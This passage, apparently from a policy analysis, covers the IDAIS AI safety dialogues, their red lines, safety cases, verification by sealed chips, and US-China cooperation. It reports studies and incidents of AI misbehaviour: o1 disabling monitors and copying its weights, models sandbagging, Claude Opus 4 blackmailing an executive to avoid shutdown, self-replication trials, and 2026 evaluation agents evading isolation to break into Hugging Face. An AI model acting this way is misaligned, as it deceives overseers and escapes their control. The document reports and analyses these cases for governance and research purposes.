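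Rivals have shared safety technology when they could separate it from the dangerous technology. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. These early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Few AI safety techniques can be separated so easily from the system they protect.

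The climate comparison can also blur responsibility, because billions of people contribute to climate change, whereas a small number of companies build the most capable AI systems. Blomquist and colleagues worry that describing safety as everyone's task could let those companies and their governments off too lightly. If one of those companies is careless, extra research money from other countries may do little to compensate.

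The signatories covered the theory in one sentence, writing that the global nature of the risks makes it necessary to recognise safety as a global public good. They then asked states to "carve out" AI safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities. This is possible only if safety can be distinguished from capabilities, a question Bucknall and colleagues examined the following year.

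### Someone to call in an emergency

The signatories' first proposal was for every state to give an authority the power to detect serious AI incidents and respond to them. These national authorities would then commit to common rules on registering models, disclosing information about them and reporting incidents, and would agree on contingency plans and tripwires. The signatories did not define tripwires, but the term usually means warning signs that oblige somebody to act.

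One tripwire might be a test in which a model copies itself to another computer without help. A laboratory that saw this would stop the model and inform its national authority, perhaps within a day. The authority would warn its counterparts abroad, who would check whether any laboratory in their own countries was training a similar model. Without such a plan, the news might pass through diplomats who don't know what it means, or might not reach the other country at all.

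An international body would bring the authorities together. At first it would ensure that states adopted the minimum measures. Over time it could also set verification standards and use them to check that each country was enforcing the safety rules at home. Countries could gain or lose access to foreign markets depending on the result. In the longer term the signatories wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. They did not say which organisation would run it, how members would vote or what would happen if one of them refused an inspection.

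This went well beyond the "coordination process" that the group had requested at Ditchley Park. As in Beijing, the weakness of the market penalty is that it would have the least effect on the two countries that matter most. Emergency reporting is a more modest request and needs less trust. A government benefits from hearing about a runaway system abroad even if it dislikes the government that reports it, and the report doesn't have to explain how the system works. The AI-incident channel with China that Washington announced in September 2026 partly overlaps with this proposal.

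In 2024 it was unclear who would have answered such a call in China. The United States and Britain already had AI safety institutes, but CnAISDA did not launch until February 2025.

### The safety assurance framework

The second and most detailed proposal is a safety assurance framework, under which developers would have to show their own national authorities, through testing and argument, that their systems will not cross red lines such as those set out in Beijing. The signatories presented the framework as a way to build on the voluntary commitments some companies had already made and to make those commitments consistent.

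The process starts with early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability that suggest a model has crossed a red line or is close to one. For the line on weapons, the threshold might be helping with a failed laboratory procedure as well as a graduate student can. A model could reach that level well before anyone showed that it would help an amateur make a pathogen. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, so most developers would face little extra work. The drawback is that a model that hid its abilities on the first test would escape the closer examination meant for such models.

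The signatories wanted developers of models above the threshold to submit a safety case as well as test their models. They argued that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and cannot guarantee that it is safe. A safety case is a structured argument of the kind that engineers in other dangerous industries already write. The version of the statement that IDAIS published describes it as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe.

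A developer might find that one request in 1,000 for help with a nerve agent gets past the model's training to refuse, and that a separate filter on the answers misses one dangerous answer in 100. If the two safeguards fail independently, one request in 100,000 succeeds. But a phrasing that fools the model, perhaps a request in code, may well fool the filter too. If the same phrasing always defeated both, one request in 1,000 would succeed, which is 100 times as many. An auditor reading this case would learn little by repeating the multiplication and more by looking for such phrasings.

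Gardels printed a slightly different text in the Berggruen Institute's magazine. In that version, the developer has to show that its design "achieves a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner". This wording doesn't require the developer to convince "the scientific community", which would be hard while scientists disagree so much about AI risk. It also seems to leave more room for sound arguments that are hard to quantify, such as evidence that a model never learned the relevant chemistry.

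The safety case would also cover the company itself, including its incentives and who is accountable for what. An auditor might ask, for example, whether a manager whose bonus depends on the release date can overrule the safety team. The signatories suggested that engineers should have a personal duty to protect the public, like the duties of doctors and lawyers.

The Venice statement says that states "should" require regular testing for dangerous abilities. It also says that independent auditors should examine a model before release, with enough access to staff, systems and records to verify the developer's claims. For models above the thresholds, states "could" require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release, so the measure closest to a licence is optional. At Ditchley Park, the group had wanted developers to satisfy regulators before releasing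 such models, and also during training for the most advanced ones.

The statement is also inconsistent about whether it covers models that a company uses only in-house. In the summary, developers make a safety case before "deploying" a model, but the detailed section applies to systems that they "develop or deploy" and mentions approval before further training. The detailed section's wording would cover an internal research agent that no customer uses.

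Developers would have to keep checking their systems after release, partly because AI systems increasingly interact with one another in ways that nobody can test in advance. The signatories suggested continuous automated monitoring, central databases of incidents, and reports on where critical systems rely on AI. They also wanted automatic checks that the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. If a developer had argued that a model was safe because it could not reach the internet, and a customer then connected it, the check would detect the connection and shut the model down safely. A developer can build this into a service it runs on its own computers, but this is much harder for a model whose weights anyone can download, since whoever runs it can delete the check.

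Countries could write their own versions of the framework, but the signatories wanted them to recognise one another's. A Chinese regulator, however, would need a way to check an American safety case before accepting it.

### Paying for research on verification

The third proposal was to fund research into ways of doing that checking, along with basic research on AI safety, through a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. In the IDAIS version, these funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of worldwide spending on AI research and development. In the text that Gardels printed, the target is a third, the same figure as in the Ditchley and Beijing statements. If his was an earlier draft, the signatories softened the target before they published it. "A significant fraction" is vague enough that a government could claim to have met it at almost any level of spending.

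The signatories wanted researchers in many countries to do the work, with money from many governments and philanthropists, so that no single sponsor could influence the results. The detailed section also says corporations should support the funds. This is in some tension with the aim of independence, because part of the research would be on ways to detect wrongdoing by companies.

Regulators could first use verification domestically, to check a developer's test results and confirm that the safeguards in its safety case were in place. States might later use the same methods to check that a rival was applying its own framework or had declared its large training runs honestly. The signatories listed as methods independent audits, software that records a developer's actions, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They also wanted international teams to develop these methods and try to break them.

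They argued that trusted verification had previously allowed states to make agreements despite geopolitical tension. Bucknall and colleagues give two precedents. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet specialists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear weapons. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory with approved sensors of a fixed resolution, and could inspect the aircraft first. Verification was probably easier in both cases than it would be for AI, because a large nuclear explosion shakes the ground and an airfield is visible from above, but a training run in a data centre looks much like any other computing work.

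### Checking a foreign laboratory's claim

A Chinese safety authority would have trouble checking a California laboratory's claim that its new model cannot help an amateur make a nerve agent. An American authority would have the same trouble with a laboratory in Shanghai.

The Chinese authority would want evidence that the test was difficult enough to reveal a dangerous model. It would need to know that the laboratory had tested the model its customers use and reported every result, not just the most reassuring one. It would also want some assurance that the model was not failing on purpose.

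The laboratory would refuse to hand over the model's weights, since anyone who had them would have the model. It would also want to protect its training data and the details of its safety filters, which could help people get around them. Its government might forbid it to share test questions that contained information about weapons. The Chinese authority would want to keep its own questions secret, because they would reveal some of what China knows about nerve agents, and a laboratory that saw them could train the model to fail those particular questions.

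The authority could question the model over the internet, as a customer would. The laboratory would keep its weights, but it would see every question and could secretly switch the authority's account to a weaker model. Alternatively, an auditor that both sides trust, perhaps from a third country, could examine everything and report only a conclusion. This works well if the auditor is competent and discreet, but both governments know that one employee could do enormous damage by leaking the weights.

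A third method uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip that even the computer's own operating system cannot read. The chip can also produce a signed report of what software is running inside that area, which people can check remotely. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) clearly explains both functions.

Here, the two sides would first read and approve the program that runs the test. The laboratory would load its encrypted weights into the sealed area, and the authority would load its encrypted questions. The chip would decrypt them inside, run the test and release only the score. The signed report would include digital fingerprints of the program and the weights. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone changes the file, the code changes, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The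 authority would also send a random number at the start, which the report would have to contain, so that the laboratory could not submit an old report. The authority would then check the signature, which it can trace back to the chip's manufacturer.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose a system along these lines and add a public register of results. Users could then confirm that the laboratory is giving them the same model that passed. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), researchers have built a prototype of a test that keeps the model secret from the tester and the questions secret from the developer.

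Say the model solves 9 of the authority's 200 problems, and an older model that everyone considers harmless solved 8. The authority now has good evidence that the model did badly on this test, but weaker evidence for the laboratory's claim about what an amateur could do with the model's help. The laboratory might also have trained the model to hide all knowledge of nerve-agent chemistry until a user types a password, which it could do without seeing the questions. The authority could ask to train the model briefly on related problems inside the sealed area, which may bring out hidden knowledge, but the laboratory would have to agree. The signed report covers only the model that the laboratory chose to submit, so it would not reveal a second one in another building.

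The score is also sensitive, because China could learn from it how good an American model is at weapons chemistry. The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing on a pass mark in advance and having the chip report only whether the model scored above or below it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies the secure mode of Nvidia's H100 chip as the most relevant existing system, because the sealed area is on the AI chip itself. It judges that using such chips for this purpose still requires research and development. The Chinese authority would also be relying on an American manufacturer's signature to check an American laboratory. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), simple versions of these techniques will probably be available soon, but existing AI chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Even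 with perfect chips, many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify, because the science of testing is at an early stage. Secure hardware can therefore resolve much of the dispute about cheating, but the two countries would still have to agree on what a good test is.

### Which research could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues examined this question in 2025 for four areas of technical work that governments or experts had proposed for cooperation: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They cited the Venice meeting as a source for verification. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes shared computers and testing software. Evaluations are methods for measuring what a model can do.

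They rated each area for four ways in which cooperation could go wrong.

| Area | Advances AI capabilities worldwide | Gives a rival an advantage | Exposes sensitive information | Creates opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
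| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

They favour verification and protocols because of these ratings, which are expert judgements, not measurements. They did not rank the areas any more finely, and the rows are in order of rating.

Protocols came out safest because people who write a standard mostly write down what is already common knowledge. Their main risk is political, since governments and companies have used standards bodies to favour their own industries. Infrastructure came out least safe because a computing cluster for safety research can also train a dangerous model.

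Verification scored well because it usually confirms something a developer has already claimed, and so reveals little new information. But an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also learn how its security works, and a country that helps design a verification tool could build in a way to fake its own compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the software and paying outsiders to find flaws in it.

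Evaluations are more sensitive because a good tester has to get the best possible performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A country that shared its best testing methods with a rival might therefore help the rival get more out of its own models. Secrecy also makes it harder to jointly test whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks, though not whether they give false or biased answers.

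This complicates the Venice proposals, which rely on tests of those dangerous abilities. The sealed test could partly solve the problem, because two countries could design the secure equipment together while keeping their questions secret, though each would still have to judge the quality of its own questions.

The study considered only the risks of cooperation and left the benefits to later work. Writing a protocol together could be very safe but do little to improve anyone's safety, while joint work on evaluations might be worth the greater risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, cites the study to support cooperation on certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. It compares such work to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. The study's ratings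 support cooperation on verification methods and risk-management standards better than cooperation on risk evaluations.

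## July 2025: the Shanghai statement on deception

The Beijing signatories had put deception last on their list of five red lines, although a model that hides its abilities would make the tests for the other four unreliable. The fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, dealt mainly with deception. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao heads. It was the forum's first dialogue as an independent non-profit, a change it had announced in May (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025).

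The scientists were in Shanghai just before the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI event, which Premier Li Qiang opened on 26 July. NetEase reported that they signed the joint statement on 25 July. According to IDAIS (2025), they presented it to senior Chinese officials and to executives of Chinese technology companies. The organisers did not name the officials, and this time they did not say how warmly the officials received it.

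More is publicly known about Geoffrey Hinton's meetings. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) shows him on 24 July with Chen Jining, the city's party secretary. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) adds that Yao was there and that Chen sits on the Politburo, the party's 24-member leadership body. Chen met them as experts attending the conference, a day before the signing, so this was probably not the session where the group presented its statement. During the conference Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and told him that AI must remain under human control.

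The official accounts don't show which risks they discussed. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, as he did in public that week. In his conference speech, he said AI agents would want to survive and to achieve the goals people gave them (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*).

### What the signatories said had changed

In Shanghai, 32 signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts". The signatories at Ditchley Park had warned that future systems might escape human control, and those in Beijing had wanted tests ready before anyone crossed a red line. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, found much of the rest of it familiar but read the sentence about existing systems as a sign of greater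 urgency.

A model has the capability to disable a monitoring program if it succeeds when a tester asks it to, and the propensity if it tends to do so unasked. Capability is easier to establish because a tester can ask and watch what happens. Propensity depends on the situation, which researchers usually have to invent.

IDAIS's summary mentions several case studies in the statement without naming them. The best-known experiments from the eight months before the statement show what such evidence can establish.

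Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* in December 2024. Its researchers gave models a goal and let them find documents suggesting that their developers would interfere with it. When OpenAI's o1 read that a monitoring system would stop it from pursuing its goal, it tried to switch the system off in 5% of trials. When it read that a new model would replace it, it tried to copy what appeared to be its own weights over the new model in 2% of trials. Some models also deliberately did worse on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove their skills.

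These rates are low, and the researchers had told the models to pursue the goal single-mindedly. But the arithmetic result shows the behaviour the Beijing signatories had feared.

In June 2025 Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported tests of 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of trials, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The rates therefore show what models will do in that situation, but are little evidence of how often it arises in practice.

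In the same study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55% of the time when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and about 7% of the time when it wrote that it was probably in a test. The model may behave better whenever it suspects a test, in which case safety tests make it look safer than it is. Or it may treat an obvious fiction as a game. Both explanations fit the data, and a regulator deciding whether to approve the model would need to know which is right.

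### The Fudan study and the line on copying

In December 2024 Xudong Pan, who later signed the Shanghai statement, and three colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, which claimed that AI had already crossed one of the red lines on the Beijing list. They tested two models whose weights anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. They connected each model to software that let it plan and run commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself, and gave it no further help. A trial counted as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end.

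Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. With so few trials, Llama's true success rate could be from about 19% to 81% at 95% confidence, and Qwen's could be as low as 55%. Even the lower figures would show that the models could do the task. In further scenarios, the group had the models copy themselves to avoid a shutdown, and had each copy make another. The researchers pointed out that OpenAI and Google had rated their own, stronger models at the lowest level of risk for self-replication.

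The main objections concern how closely the task resembles a real escape. The weights were already on a machine the model could use, so the model had to find some files, copy them and start a program. This takes skill at fixing errors, but a short script written by a person could do the same. To escape from a company, a model would also have to get past the company's security, obtain and pay for computers elsewhere, and keep the copies running after somebody noticed.

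Britain's AI Security Institute tested those other steps separately in *RepliBench* (April 2025). The best model it examined, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on 15 of 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine. Models could rent computers from cloud companies and steal weights that had simple protection, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that no current model posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that models were improving quickly.

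The researchers also told the models to replicate, which looks like the human approval that the Beijing line requires. Pan and his colleagues could answer that a model able to replicate when told to could also replicate without being told to. But the Beijing signatories had not said whether the line applied to a model alone or to a model together with its developer's security, and the Fudan group tested only the model alone.

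The Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the dialogue's hosts, reached a different conclusion that same week. It published a risk framework with Concordia AI and a technical report on tests of 18 leading models against it. The framework has red lines, and yellow lines that serve as early warnings. The laboratory found that no model had crossed a red line in any area tested, and that only some reasoning models had crossed the yellow line for self-replication or for deception. Two Shanghai institutions with researchers among the signatories therefore disagreed about whether AI had crossed the red line for self-replication, mostly because they defined it differently.

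### What the signatories asked for

The signatories' first demand was for safety assurance from developers, similar to the Venice framework. Governments would require rigorous tests, including attempts by experts to make a model misbehave, and monitoring before and after release. According to NetEase's account, outside assessors would also take part before release. Little of this was new, but monitoring after release matters more if models behave differently when they suspect a test.

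The second demand was for global red lines that parties can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. The group had already asked for red lines in Beijing and for a coordinating body in Venice, but the Shanghai red lines were of a different kind. Concordia AI describes them as "behavioral", and IDAIS says they cover actions that AI must never take, whereas several of the Beijing red lines limited what a system was able to do.

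A line on behaviour is easier for companies to accept than one on ability. A developer could keep a model that is good at finding security holes and sell it to companies that want to fix their software, as long as the model never attacks anyone without authorisation. But while inspectors can test ability in advance, they can judge future behaviour only from a sample, and a deceptive model may behave differently outside it. Behavioural lines therefore need monitoring in ordinary use, so a foreign inspector would have to ask for much more than a test score.

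The two governments also distrust each other's evidence. Dong, a Tsinghua University scholar, says in the August 2026 article *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Beijing cannot separate tests built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, while Washington is not much reassured by Chinese pledges that no outsider has checked. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called for red lines to be in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Transformer judged at the time that American opposition made concrete results unlikely.

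The third demand, for systems that are safe by design, was the newest. Developers usually train a model first and then train it to refuse dangerous requests or put filters around it. The signatories wanted research into systems that are safe from the start. In Beijing they had mentioned mathematical proofs and quantitative guarantees, but as ways to demonstrate that a finished system was safe. Yao gave a reason for the new demand in an interview that week, saying that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*).

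A Shanghai AI Laboratory project announced at the conference illustrates what such guarantees could look like. It applies formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program meets a precise description, to code that AI agents write. For example, an agent that wrote a program to tidy a company's files would also have to supply a proof that the program never deletes anything outside one folder. A small, well-understood checker would accept or reject the proof. The company would not need to trust the agent, because the checker would reject a false proof even from a deceptive agent. Like the proofs suggested in Beijing, the method works only for properties that people can define exactly, which rules out proving that an agent does not manipulate the finance director.

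### The fifth meeting

The fifth dialogue, planned for early 2026, took place from 17 to 19 April at the Royal Society in London. The University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted it with the Safe AI Forum. All four original conveners attended, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

In Shanghai the scientists had discussed AI systems that deceive their developers, but in London they discussed criminals, terrorists and lone individuals using systems that work as intended. They predicted that groups "with minimal capacity" would gain some of states' cyberattack abilities within a year, and said some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly, and mentioned loss of control once, near the end, among future risks.

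This may have been a shrewd choice, because a gang that shuts down hospitals threatens both governments and takes orders from neither. The United States and China can cooperate against it without settling their suspicions of each other. The signatories said that both countries, as leading developers, had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

Their proposals were more specific than those from Shanghai. Governments and developers would agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger tests and a delayed release, and would write these levels into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". During the delay, trusted defenders would get early access to the model and repair the weaknesses it found. The signatories considered this most important for models with published weights, since a developer can't recall them.

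For biology, they wanted developers of such models to remove the most dangerous knowledge about pathogens from the training data. Anyone who downloads a model can strip out its training to refuse, but it is harder to extract knowledge the model never learned. They acknowledged that filtering would only slow the spread of these abilities. They also wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, so that a supplier would notice a customer ordering parts of a dangerous virus, whether or not AI had designed it.

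They offered stronger evidence of AI's knowledge than of its ability to help with practical laboratory work. They wrote that in two years leading systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on open-ended questions, experimental protocols and laboratory troubleshooting. On hands-on work, they said only that by mid-2025 AI could help non-experts with "some steps". Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) prints the English and Chinese versions, which give different figures for what is at risk. The English has trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

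### The July 2026 break-in and the claim of 2025

By early 2026 the Shanghai signatories' claim about present systems had more support. That February the International AI Safety Report (2026) found that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Bengio chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that several worries had been "only theoretical until this year". He had signed the Shanghai statement, so he was not a neutral judge of it, but many of the report's contributors had not signed it.

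From 11 to 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents were being evaluated on their hacking skills at the time.

METR, an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers.

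Apollo and Anthropic wrote the emails and memos used in their experiments, but Hugging Face was a real company with real customers. The break-in is therefore better evidence for the Shanghai claim than anything available in 2025, at least for capability. The agents got around a restriction their developer had imposed, and OpenAI did not identify them as the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended.

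The use of an unauthorised message board is weaker evidence of deception, because agents can use one either to hide from their overseers or as a convenient way to share work. The motive that METR inferred is closer to a student's interest in the marking scheme than to a wish to survive. The people in charge lost control for a time without noticing, but this was not loss of control in the full sense, because OpenAI was able to contain the agents once it knew.

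Poor engineering seems to have played a large part in other incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations, some as early as April, during evaluations that staff had set up incorrectly. The news agency Anadolu reported that a malicious software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argues that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not an existential risk. Hinton expects more such incidents. In *Godfather of AI*, Egan quotes him as saying that smarter systems will have "more and more ability to escape control".

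LeCun and Hinton could both be right about the July breach. A properly sealed test would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, so the breach was an engineering failure. But sealing the test would not have changed what the agents tried to do, and their successors will probably be better at finding gaps. To help settle how much this matters, researchers could put the same agents in a secure copy of the internet, tell them clearly which systems are off limits, and count how many still attack those systems.

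On 13 October 2026, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee standards for containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep a register of serious incidents. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they want such models kept off outside networks at first, under independent oversight. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents in July, so independent oversight may matter more than the isolation rule.

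## Who took part and with what official backing

Fifty-eight people signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements, and 25 of them worked in China. Six people signed all four. They were Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell, Gillian Hadfield, and Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide, from the organising bodies FAR.AI and the Safe AI Forum. Eight more signed three. Geoffrey Hinton, the Oxford governance scholar Robert Trager, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, signed the last three of the four, from Beijing to Shanghai. Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the first three. The other two were Ya-Qin Zhang and Chen Xin, a doctoral student in Zurich. These fourteen people account for 48 of the 106 signatures. Tsinghua University names Yao, Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang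 as signatories of the London statement of April 2026, so Yao, Bengio and Russell have signed all five.

### Counting the signatures

The dialogues' own website, International Dialogues on AI Safety, lists 19 signatories for Ditchley Park, 24 for Beijing, 31 for Venice and 32 for Shanghai. They are grouped below by the country where their employers are based.

| Employer based in | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
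|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| United States | 8 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Canada | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Other European countries | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Singapore | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| International organisation (OECD) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No affiliation listed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 |

The same people divide like this by type of employer.

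| Type of employer | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 12 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| Chinese state-backed laboratories and institutes | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Companies | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Foreign public bodies, the OECD and standards bodies | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Think tanks and other independent organisations | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The organisers (Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI) | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
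| No affiliation listed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

For people with several jobs, the second table uses the first current one listed on the website. The three signatories from the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, including Yao, count as university staff because all three also work at Tsinghua. Fu Ying has no affiliation on the website, but she also counts as university staff because she leads a research centre at Tsinghua. The website lists some people under newer jobs. For example, Hadfield appears under Johns Hopkins throughout, although she was at the University of Toronto when she went to Beijing.

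The Chinese share was about a fifth at Ditchley Park, a third in Venice, and roughly half at the two meetings in China. The choice of host also seems to affect who signs. The Beijing academy co-hosted the 2024 meeting in Beijing, and its founding chairman, chairman and director all signed. Nobody from the academy signed in Shanghai, where five signatories came from the two local hosts. Someone whose name is missing is therefore more likely to have been left off the guest list than to have changed their mind.

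No signatory is listed with an employer in Japan, South Korea, India or Russia. Five of the 31 signatories in Venice worked for the organisers, so "scientists" is a slightly loose description of the group.

The counts are not quite certain, because a second IDAIS page, which tags people with the statements they signed, lists 20, 25 and 33 names for the first three meetings. It adds Conor McGurk, a co-founder of the Safe AI Forum, to Ditchley Park and Beijing, and Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song to Venice. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, gives the same 19 names as the shorter Ditchley Park list and dates that meeting to 18–20 October 2023.

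Ya-Qin Zhang certainly went to Venice. His own institute, Tsinghua AIR, reported it in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), which describes him as joining the others' call to governments. Either he signed and his name was left off one page, or he only attended and was tagged by mistake. If he did sign, he too has signed all five.

Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, was a prominent participant in Shanghai but did not sign the statement, although two of his researchers, Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie, did. He may have declined because a director's signature looks more like the laboratory's position than a researcher's does, or he may not have been asked. No signatory is listed with a post in a Chinese ministry, so the senior officials who met the group in Beijing and Shanghai seem not to have signed.

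### The Chinese signatories

Seven of the 25 people who worked in China have posts at Tsinghua University. Singer and colleagues note that the presidents of Chinese universities are generally party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national objectives. What such a university publicises is therefore some guide to what it thinks the party will accept. One Tsinghua institute reported the Venice statement in 2024 and printed the full London statement in Chinese and English in 2026, so Tsinghua presumably did not expect trouble for doing so. This does not show that any ministry agrees with the dialogues' proposals.

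Three of the Tsinghua signatories are close enough to the leadership that officials probably know what they sign. Yao is China's only Turing Award winner, and Xi Jinping publicly praised his scientific work in a letter. Yao has also given warnings within China, comparing advanced AI to a new species at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai and saying that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

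Xue Lan is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the science ministry's advisory body when it published ethical norms for AI in 2021, which included a call to keep AI under human control. He also led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. The paper appeared in July 2024, two months before the Venice statement, and the phrase may have come from the Ditchley statement.

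Fu Ying, a former vice minister, is one of the highest-ranking women in the history of China's foreign ministry. In 2019 she led the drafting of a set of AI principles, including that AI should be safe and controllable. She is no longer an official, but she would know better than most computer scientists which statements would embarrass her old colleagues. Her three signatures are therefore probably better evidence that the leadership had no strong objection than any number of signatures from assistant professors.

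People from state-backed laboratories are more exposed than university staff because the state supports their whole institution, not just a department. All three senior figures of the Beijing academy signed in 2024, which suggests they expected no trouble for it. But the academy hosted that meeting, and a host's refusal to sign would have looked awkward.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Wei Kai, who directs its AI institute, and his colleague Hu Naying signed the Shanghai statement, becoming the first signatories from a ministry think tank. Both also hold posts in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body that the ministry guides. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that the alliance released. None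 of those three companies had a signatory at IDAIS, so Wei and Hu gave the scientists an indirect route to them.

Staff of a ministry's think tank would normally ask a superior before signing a text about red lines and international inspection. If Wei asked, the superior presumably agreed. That permission would be the closest thing to official approval on any of the four lists, but it would not commit the ministry to carrying out the text's proposals.

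Six signatories came from Chinese companies. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist and a Tsinghua professor, signed in Venice, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed in Shanghai. Tian Tian, who runs RealAI, signed in both Beijing and Shanghai. The sixth was the investor Tian Suning.

The companies' presence is the weakest evidence of official approval, because a company may sign for its own reasons. RealAI, for instance, sells AI security products and would gain customers if governments made safety testing compulsory. Still, a Chinese developer needs its regulators' goodwill to release a model, so it would probably avoid a text that it expected to annoy them. The choice of signatory is better evidence about the companies themselves, since a chief executive can order staff to run a test,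 while a head of research usually has to persuade somebody first.

### The Western signatories and the American government

Most of the Western signatories are academics, who need nobody's permission to sign.

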